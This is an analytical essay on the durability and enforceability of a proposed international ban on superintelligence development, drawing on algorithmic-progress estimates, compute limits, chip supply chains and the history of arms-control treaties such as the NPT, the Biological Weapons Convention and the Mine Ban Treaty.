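Countries are also more tempted to cheat when they expect to get away with it, so worse detection can lead to more attempts. In one of Allison and Herzog's scenarios, AI rapidly makes secret nuclear programmes easier to hide, and there is a 33% chance that at least one goes undetected within ten years. When they let the number of attempts rise as detection gets worse, the chance rises to 76%. They chose the strength of this effect because it seemed plausible, not from historical data, so the exact increase means little. But if detection gets worse, the hazard probably rises by more than the drop in detection alone would suggest.

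A ban could also fail without a secret project, because a government might build a superintelligence openly and dare the others to stop it. Allison and Herzog, following the political scientist Vipin Narang, distinguish "hiding" a weapons programme from "sprinting" towards a weapon in the open. The risk of an open attempt adds to the risk of a secret one. If the chance of a successful open attempt were 0.5% a year, a ban whose inspectors caught every secret project would still have a 39% chance of failing within a century. Reducing the risk of an open attempt would take threats that a powerful government believed, or good reasons for it not to want a superintelligence.

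### What a clean record can prove

Fifty years without a failure would not prove that a ban works, because fifty years is a small sample for a rare event. Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995): after n cases without a disaster, the risk per case could still be as high as about 3/n. For a ban that has held for fifty years, this is 3/50, or 6% a year.

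The rule uses the usual 95% confidence level. A ban with a 6% yearly chance of failure would last fifty years without failing only about one time in twenty, so a much higher yearly chance would be hard to reconcile with a fifty-year record of no failures. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 years without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. So no government could show from the record alone that a ban was safe enough to last a century.

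The 6% is an upper limit, though, and a poor best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using such limits in further calculations for the sake of caution can backfire. A ban with a 6% yearly risk has less than a 5% chance of lasting another fifty years. But if we start by treating every possible yearly risk as equally likely, then after fifty years without a failure, the ban has about a 50% chance of lasting fifty more. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 71%. An official who used the 6% figure might abandon a good ban because it seemed unlikely to last.

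Since these supposedly neutral assumptions differ so much, it makes sense to use whatever else is known. Inspectors could secretly build mock data centres and see how many their colleagues found. They could also count the projects they had caught, which would be more informative than the absence of failures. But catching few projects might mean either that few people were cheating or that inspectors were missing most of the cheating, so they would need both kinds of evidence.

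All of these calculations assume that the hazard stays constant. The bans with falling and rising hazards described earlier each have a 90% chance of reaching year 20 without a failure, so a clean record at that point would not distinguish them, even though their later risks are very different. To tell which ban they had, an inspector would need to look at changes in chip prices, training methods and the number of attempts. A clean record would also be misleading if a failure would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

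### Failures that come together

The formulas handle a hazard that changes over time, but they are easy to misuse when several things can go wrong at once. For example, a ban might rely on chip tracking, power monitoring and whistleblowers, each of which misses 20% of secret projects. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of projects escape all three. A 1% chance each year of a war that shuts down all three would raise the average share that escapes to about 1.8%, and governments would also be more likely to start projects during a war.

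Eubanks illustrates the problem with copies of a computer file. If somebody adds one independent copy every year and replaces any that fail, the file has about a 29% chance of lasting forever, even if each copy has a 50% chance of failing in any year. But if a disaster that destroys every copy has even a small constant chance of happening each year, the file is certain to be lost eventually. A ban can likewise have many kinds of inspection and still depend on a few governments wanting it to continue. A revolution or a hostile new president in one of them could weaken all the inspections at once, and other countries might then start their own projects because they fear being left behind.

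Violations can also strengthen a ban. In 1991 inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq that the existing system had mostly missed. This, together with trouble in North Korea soon afterwards, led to the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider powers in countries that accept it. A model that only counted Iraq as evidence of a high hazard would leave out the improvement that followed. But if a country is caught and keeps its programme anyway, Allison and Herzog expect others to become bolder.

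They also point out that inspection methods have tended to improve in jumps, after a crisis exposed some weakness, while the technology that helps people cheat improves more steadily. A superintelligence ban could benefit from such a crisis only if inspectors caught the illegal project before it succeeded.

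## Whether AI gets harder to restrict with time

If training methods kept improving during a ban, a project that once needed a giant data centre could eventually be run on hardware that fits in a garage. That would push up the ban's hazard rate however well inspectors did their jobs. Other changes, such as hidden chips wearing out, would push it down. Whether the rate would rise or fall overall depends mostly on how fast the computing power needed for training would keep shrinking under a ban, and the evidence on that is poor.

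### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Scher and colleagues assume in their draft treaty that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but not later stages such as training it to reason.

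Some newer estimates are much higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least computation. The computation needed for a given level fell 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold in a weighted average. His overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. Ho has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

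Two indirect methods give figures close to the old one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.2-fold, but it uses the falling price of running models, which is not quite the same as the cost of training them.

Scher's rates for individual capability levels ran from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and a critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. Developers may also have tuned later models to do well on the benchmarks. The critic still thought threefold was too low, and predicted roughly a 13-fold fall over the next year on Scher's measure.

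More importantly for a ban, Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Once a company has built a capable model, others can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. A superintelligence would have to exist before anyone could distil it. The very high rates are therefore much better evidence of how quickly a small project could copy today's best models than of how quickly it could build something new.

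### How long a compute limit lasts

Suppose a capability needs C operations today, the law allows L, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. The capability fits under the limit after

ln(C / L) / ln(r) years

The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the draft treaty's limit is 10²⁴. The table shows how long a capability that now needs 10²⁶ FLOP would take to come within reach of three kinds of developer. The first trains at the legal limit. The second runs 16 chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, for a year at the speed used in earlier examples. The third runs one home computer, a quarter as fast as one of those chips, for a year.

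| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Run at the 10²⁴ limit | 16 unmonitored chips | One home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold (MIRI's guess for catching up) | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3.5 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's guess) | 2 years | 2.7 years | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold (the draft treaty's figure) | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 1.3-fold | 18 years | 24 years | 40 years |
| 1.1-fold | 48 years | 65 years | 109 years |

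We can't use these figures to predict when someone could build a superintelligence at home, because nobody knows whether it would take 10²⁶ operations or 10³⁰. Each extra factor of 100 in the number of operations needed adds another period as long as the one in the first column. There may also be a minimum amount of computation below which no method works. If that minimum is so high that building a superintelligence always takes a large data centre, the hazard would eventually stop rising.

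Officials could lower the limit as methods improved, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think a site with 10,000 chips is probably still easy to find. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. After a few reductions, officials would mostly be unable to enforce the limit.

So a ban that restricts only computing power works for a few years before people start to get around it. If the ban also slows research to the rates in the last two rows of the table, that might take several decades.

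### Gains that appear only at large scale

A compute limit alone might slow the research. Ho and colleagues had credited better methods with a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of that gain. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested or found in the literature accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

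Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments at different scales. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less computation than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms. For someone with only 10¹⁶ operations available, the gain over a decade might have been just 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

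If this is right, researchers under a compute limit would struggle to use many new methods, or even to find out which ones work. It would also support the estimate, from the online discussion of Plan A, that about 90% of progress depends on scale.

However, Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³. Ho and colleagues had looked for gains of this kind in their own data and judged them negligible. The treaty's limit is also nearly 80 times the 2023 budget in the calculation, so a project just below it would already get most of the transformer's benefit. And *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they kept getting bigger computers to try them on. If they had only small computers, they might find different methods.

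Some progress clearly doesn't need a big computer. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained small models with every combination of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Together, better recipes and better text reduced the computation needed by 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better text alone reduced it 12-fold, and better recipes alone 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which a single chip can perform in about seven hours, so an inspector counting data centres would not notice them.

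The gains from better text may run out, because most of these collections were selected from the same crawl of the web. Patel and Han also think careful selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text.

### Whether governments could slow research

Governments would have to cut the pace of progress by about three-quarters (comparing logarithms) to slow a threefold yearly fall to 1.3-fold, and by more than 90% to slow it to 1.1-fold.

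The draft treaty's research ban relies on the small number of people who do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors would interview the researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also pay the researchers to do other work, as a centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

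Inspectors could also detect banned research by checking which methods training runs use. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules. This wouldn't work for runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody would monitor.

A cut of three-quarters seems achievable while the ban has broad support. The ban would end the companies' research budgets, open publication and large experiments at once, and most researchers would rather have a legal job. A cut of 90% that lasts for fifty years is much less plausible. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. If a few of them worked on an unusual approach with ordinary computers, an intelligence agency would struggle to detect them, as Scher and colleagues admit.

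Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about 7-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. One such discovery per decade would average a 1.2-fold reduction a year, even if nobody found anything else. The human brain learns from far less data than any current model, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. If a small group found one, inspectors might get no warning.

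### Chips and copied models

Computation per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Cheaper computation doesn't change how many operations a capability needs, but it lets more people afford them. The draft treaty restricts research on more efficient chips partly because they use less electricity, which makes a secret site easier to hide.

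A growing stock of chips can undermine an agreement even when every chip is in a declared building. In Gan's model, two rival countries stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. Two years later it would need less than six months, which leaves much less time to notice and respond. On Gan's illustrative numbers, the deal is worth keeping for both sides for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, while doubling it means the deal is never worth keeping for both sides. These results depend heavily on the assumed growth in computing power. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council could cap yearly chip production, which would make the catch-up time shrink considerably more slowly.

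In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who argued against an indefinite pause) also worries about secret chip stockpiles. A government that expects a ban may hoard chips before the ban starts, and few governments would let rivals inspect a military data centre.

A finished model is harder still to control. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove to others that it had done so. Peter Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent such a model from being trained. Once it exists, they would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

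### AI that does the research

The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, because Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that those models couldn't do much to bring superintelligence closer. If a permitted model can invent better training methods, anyone with spare chips could use it in place of a research staff, and the chips would appear to be doing ordinary work. Interviewing human researchers would then achieve very little.

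How much this staff could achieve under a compute limit is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Once A is greater than T, better methods add nothing until somebody trains with more compute, so a million AI researchers would be stuck at the limit. Real progress is surely less rigid than this. Epoch AI expects limited training compute to be a strong brake on AI-led research, though not a complete one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) comes to a similar view about shortages of training data, which it expects to slow such research without stopping it.

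AI could also help researchers select better training text, which involves many small experiments. An AI could run these on a modest cluster, and they are the kind of work inspectors are least likely to see.

### What would make a ban easier to keep

Advanced chips are very hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print them. Three companies make most of the specialized memory that the chips need. Peter Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature, so a secret rival to this supply chain is unlikely to appear soon.

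MIRI expects chips kept outside an agreement to break down or become obsolete, and their useful life is typically a few years. So a secret stockpile is most dangerous early in the ban, as long as inspectors track every new chip.

Inspection would probably improve over the same period. Scher and colleagues estimate that it will take another two to five years to develop chips that can securely report how they are used. Until then, inspectors could replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, which are good enough for running a model but not for training one with present methods. If inspectors trusted no other method, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

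Expertise might fade as well. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on judgement that people learn on the job, so the weapons could be partly "uninvented" if a generation never practised. Training a very large model also takes a lot of unwritten know-how. But AI researchers have published far more than bomb designers did, and a patient group could relearn much of that know-how from old papers and code, perhaps with an AI model's help.

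People who grow up under a ban may come to see building a superintelligence as unthinkable, or they may wonder why earlier generations feared it. Norms could therefore make the ban more or less likely to fail over time, and we can't tell which from the properties of AI itself.

Most of these effects would help early on. Once hidden chips have worn out and inspectors have found all the large sites, neither effect can reduce the risk further, but better methods keep accumulating. A well-run ban would therefore probably get safer for about its first ten years and then slowly become more fragile, unless research almost stopped.

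### Countries that stay out

All of this assumes that the important countries have joined. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't restrict anyone else, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

MIRI wants the treaty's members to make staying out unattractive. Countries that joined could use the coalition's supervised data centres, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could refuse to import their AI services. An outsider that tried to build a superintelligence would face the same escalating response as a country that had left the treaty.

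Researchers can move more easily than chip factories. The members would therefore forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere in the world, and researchers who moved abroad to do it would risk arrest. The members would also pay for safer jobs at home, which would make researchers more expensive for an outsider to hire.

The coalition would have to leave outsiders with very few chips. At the speed used above, 1,000 chips running for a year perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. With that many chips, outsiders could reach a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today in about two years if methods became three times as efficient each year, or in eight years if they became 1.3 times as efficient each year. MIRI accepts that outsiders' research could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a country with little computing power many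 years.

The threat of punishment may not be enough. Sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A coalition that includes both the United States and China could put far more pressure on a small country than on a large one with its own chip industry. The coalition probably couldn't survive if either the United States or China left.

### Whether the window is closing

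According to Peter Barnett, some changes that would weaken a ban are easier for governments to reverse than others. They could rebuild trust in chip monitoring, or persuade a country that had refused inspections to accept them. It would be difficult to recover chips that had spread around the world. He considers it almost impossible to undo better training methods or the release of a dangerous model.

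Chips are the most reassuring part of the evidence from 2026, because most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. Inspectors might fail to trace about a million chips, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. But a secret project would have to gather thousands of untraced chips in one place or learn to train across many small sites. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train across sites.

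The models published so far haven't made it too late to restrict AI either. In August 2026, Peter Barnett still thought people could safely keep using existing models under a ban. A single release could change this, and no government could recall the model once it was published.

AI-led research is the most urgent problem. METR attributed the doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement mostly to AI. The company achieved this with its own staff and computers, so it doesn't show what a small group could do with a downloaded model. But it suggests that the draft treaty's assumption that existing models add little to research is out of date. A ban that began now might have to cover how people use the best models, and would be harder to enforce than the one Scher and colleagues designed in 2025.

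Governments could probably still enforce a ban on large training runs, but each year of delay makes the ban harder to enforce in its later decades. Nobody can say which year would be too late, and Peter Barnett thinks governments may find out only afterwards. He recommends that they start tracking chips now, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it. These steps would not stop anyone from developing AI, so even a government that doubts the danger would lose fairly little by taking them.

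## What long-lived arms control shows

Governments have banned whole kinds of weapons by treaty since the 1960s, and we can use that record to assess a superintelligence ban. Several of these treaties are more than fifty years old and include nearly every country. But countries have built or used forbidden weapons under most of them, and such violations matter much more for superintelligence than for landmines.

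| Treaty | In force from | Members | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | About 125 | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | About 190 | In force; North Korea has left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | Almost 190 | In force |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | United States and Soviet Union, later mainly Russia | Ended in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 193 | In force |
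| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | About 160 | In force; five European countries have left |
| New START | 2011 | United States and Russia | Expired in February 2026 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Never | 178 ratifications | Waiting for nine countries |

### The nuclear treaty that beat the forecasts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The exceptions are the countries that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Those five promise to work towards disarmament, and the rest get access to civilian nuclear technology. A superintelligence ban would treat all countries alike, which would make it fairer than the NPT, but the strongest countries would have to give up more.

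In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan (Asterisk, *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*). After India's first test in 1974, the CIA named ten other countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea followed, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, which leaves nine countries with nuclear weapons today.

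The treaty was only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from the same article, compares the early NPT to a white picket fence. Much of the restraint came from the superpowers' pressure on their allies, and the United States promised to defend countries that went without a bomb. Countries that sold nuclear equipment also agreed on which exports needed inspection. By 2005, more countries had given up nuclear weapons programmes under the treaty than had started them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

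North Korea joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985, hid part of its plutonium work from inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in October 2006. No other country has left. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That is slightly generous, since North Korea did much of the preparation as a member. The treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice, and nobody wanted to fight a war on the Korean peninsula to stop North Korea from leaving.

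### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

Italy, West Germany and some others would not promise in 1968 to do without nuclear weapons for ever, so the negotiators gave the NPT an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the members had to choose by majority between extending it indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods, so simply letting it lapse was not an option. They extended it indefinitely, without a vote, as part of a package that included a call for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

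*A subtle call to greatness* attributes this result to American power. During the Cold War, countries outside the treaty could play one superpower off against the other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could entrench an arrangement that many governments thought unjust. Drafters of a superintelligence ban could copy the extension clause, but it would be harder to recreate the conditions in which one superpower had no rival.

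Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) normally review it every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail in this way. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), one important obstacle was a statement in the draft that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept it, and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

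Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and thinks they should stop focusing on such issues. That seems a fairer reading of the diplomacy. The NPT continues by default, so failing to agree on a document changes nobody's obligations. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but other governments may still notice that two nuclear-armed countries bombed a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody has tried the same with North Korea, which has them.

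### Germ weapons and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons indefinitely, but it has no inspectors. The United States had already renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for both.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of its work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik,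 defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

One of the convention's main sponsors broke it for about 17 years, on an industrial scale. The convention survived partly because nobody could prove the violation at the time, and partly because most of the other members had little interest in germ weapons. Members spent much of the 1990s designing an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the convention still has none. The American government says that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes today, which both deny.

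The Soviet germ weapons programme is probably the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research. A germ weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and a group working on forbidden training methods would look much like any other group of programmers. If dangerous AI stopped needing large data centres, inspectors might have to wait for a defector, as Western governments did.

### Chemical weapons and Syria

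The Chemical Weapons Convention has unlimited duration and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of this declared stockpile in July 2023, under OPCW inspection and 16 years after the original deadline. Few, if any, other treaties seem to have eliminated so much of a weapon that armies already had.

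Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. Investigators later found that its forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin again in 2017, in Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired missiles at Syrian bases, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Neither measure gave the inspectors a full account of the programme. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, the new authorities promised to help find whatever was left.

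The Chemical Weapons Convention has lasted mainly because most armies don't much want chemical weapons. Troops with masks and training can fight through a gas attack, so the weapons work best against civilians and badly equipped rebels. Chemical companies also supported the convention, because its members restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Neither reason applies well to superintelligence, because a government might want it very badly and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

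### Nuclear tests

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China never joined, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Members could still test underground, and did so many hundreds of times.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it can't enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments mostly stopped testing anyway. Russia's last confirmed test was in 1990, under the Soviet Union, and America's was in 1992. From 1999 until the autumn of 2025, outside monitors detected tests only by North Korea.

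This restraint has lasted because it suited the countries that could have ended it. The United States has data from more than a thousand nuclear tests and can study its weapons with computers, so China would probably learn more than the United States from a new round of testing. A worldwide network of seismic and other sensors also makes an ordinary test very hard to hide, even though the treaty that created the network has never entered into force.

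The restraint on nuclear testing now looks less secure. In October 2025 Donald Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then told his officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. American officials have since accused China of a secret test explosion in 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing*, and China denies it. Such disputes arise because it can be hard to tell whether a very small explosion took place. A compute limit would have the same weakness, because governments could accuse each other of training runs that nobody could confirm or rule out.

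### Two-country treaties

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles within about three years and inspected each other's bases. The treaty was to be of "unlimited duration", but in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended six months later, after 31 years in force. American officials also objected that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of such missiles.

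New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reports that he later offered to respect the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, but that Trump declined and said he wanted a new format that included China. New START expired in February 2026.

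The treaty of unlimited duration lasted about twice as long as the one with an expiry date, but we can't learn much about drafting from two cases. In both, relations between the two governments had broken down and a third country was growing stronger outside the agreement. These two treaties are closer precedents for a superintelligence treaty than the NPT, because the NPT can continue without North Korea, while a superintelligence treaty would need both the United States and China.

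### Landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 shows how quickly a moral consensus can weaken, even among its most sincere supporters. The treaty bans anti-personnel mines indefinitely, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours decided they might need mines to defend their borders. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

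They all left legally, with six months' notice. Ukraine couldn't, because the treaty binds a country at war until the war is over. In July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, although the text has no provision for that. So a strict exit clause didn't keep Ukraine in when its government thought the country's survival was at stake.

The treaty still has about 160 members, most of whom don't share a border with Russia.

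### Bans on weapons nobody had

Countries have followed some prohibitions much more consistently. The Antarctic Treaty has kept military bases and nuclear tests out of Antarctica since 1961. The Outer Space Treaty has banned nuclear weapons in orbit since 1967, and as far as anyone knows, no country has put one there. American officials said in 2024, however, that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites.

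In these cases, as with a superintelligence ban, governments were giving up something they did not yet have, which helped because no army or industry stood to lose an existing weapon. But bombs in orbit were never much use, since a missile on the ground does the same job more cheaply, whereas a government that gave up superintelligence would have no such substitute.

### How often countries leave treaties

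Individual cases are easy to pick to suit an argument, so larger counts are useful. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer searched the records of the United Nations and other bodies that keep treaties, and found 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, between 0.5% and 1.3% of the ratifications made up to then ended in withdrawal. That is very roughly 0.2% of memberships a year.

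Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* gives a much lower figure than Helfer's. It counts 572 withdrawals against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010, or fewer than 1 in 100. Part of the difference is that Schmidt includes only cases in which one country left while others stayed bound. Helfer also includes administrative withdrawals, such as when a country leaves an old labour convention because it has joined the replacement.

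At 0.2% a year, a treaty with 190 members would lose one about every two and a half years. The NPT has lost one in 56 years, so it has kept its members far better than average. A superintelligence treaty might do just as well, but a few countries matter much more than the others. Here is the chance that at least one of ten countries able to build a superintelligence would leave within fifty years, if they decided independently:

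- at 0.2% a year each, 1 − e^(−10 × 0.002 × 50) = 63%
- at a tenth of that rate, 1 − e^(−10 × 0.0002 × 50) = 10%

A country that left the agreement would still have to build the banned AI before anyone stopped it, so these figures are not the chances that the restrictions would fail. They also leave out countries that cheat without leaving, as the Soviet Union did.

Both counts exclude two-country treaties, so the INF Treaty and New START don't affect the averages. Helfer's list also excludes treaties that have no exit clause. Exits are concentrated in a small share of treaties. Of 5,416 multilateral agreements concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member, but the share was 14% among those concluded in the first five years of that period. Older treaties have had more time to lose members, and some are obsolete.

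Countries that leave a treaty do lose some cooperation. Schmidt compared how often other countries made new agreements with a country before and after it left a treaty. Over the seven years after it left, its former treaty partners ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it, while countries outside the treaty behaved much as before. That might make a government hesitate to quit a fisheries agreement, but it would hardly matter to one that expected a superintelligence to make it the most powerful country on Earth.

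### How long international organisations last

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organisations that governments set up together between 1815 and 2005, and found that 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. She counted an organisation as having ended if its members had dissolved it, merged it into another or replaced it, if its treaty had run out, or if it had been inactive for ten years. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within two decades.

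The death rate of international organisations depended heavily on world events. About 5% of existing organisations ended during the 1980s, 18% during the 1990s and 29% during the 1940s. That is about 0.5% a year in the 1980s, a calm decade, and more than 3% a year in the 1940s, which included most of the Second World War. *What Kills International Organizations?* also finds that outside shocks are a leading cause. Anyone who estimates a treaty's chances of surviving from a quiet period will be too optimistic about the next fifty years, which are unlikely to be quiet throughout.

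Organisations open to the whole world lasted much longer than regional ones, and European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Security organisations seemed to do worst, though this was statistically significant only when organisations with successors were counted as still alive. Large international organisations rarely end. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 cases since 1815.

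An organisation's survival also depends on who leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave, but that organisations tend to survive the departure of a dominant regional power, which often returns after reforms. That is encouraging for a trade body, but a dominant power that left a superintelligence treaty might have no reason to return.

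These figures are weak evidence of whether a prohibition works. An organisation can hold meetings for decades while its members ignore its rules, and the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted half a century with only a handful of staff. They do suggest that a ban that depends on inspectors needs an institution that can survive a world war or something like it. Only four of the 218 ended because a founding treaty ran out, so an expiry date is a much smaller threat than a shock nobody planned for.

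### Whether the NPT caused the restraint

Most countries that joined the NPT might never have built a bomb anyway. If so, its good record reflects which countries joined rather than what the treaty did. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this is hard to settle. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so membership alone doesn't distinguish a Sweden from a Libya. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

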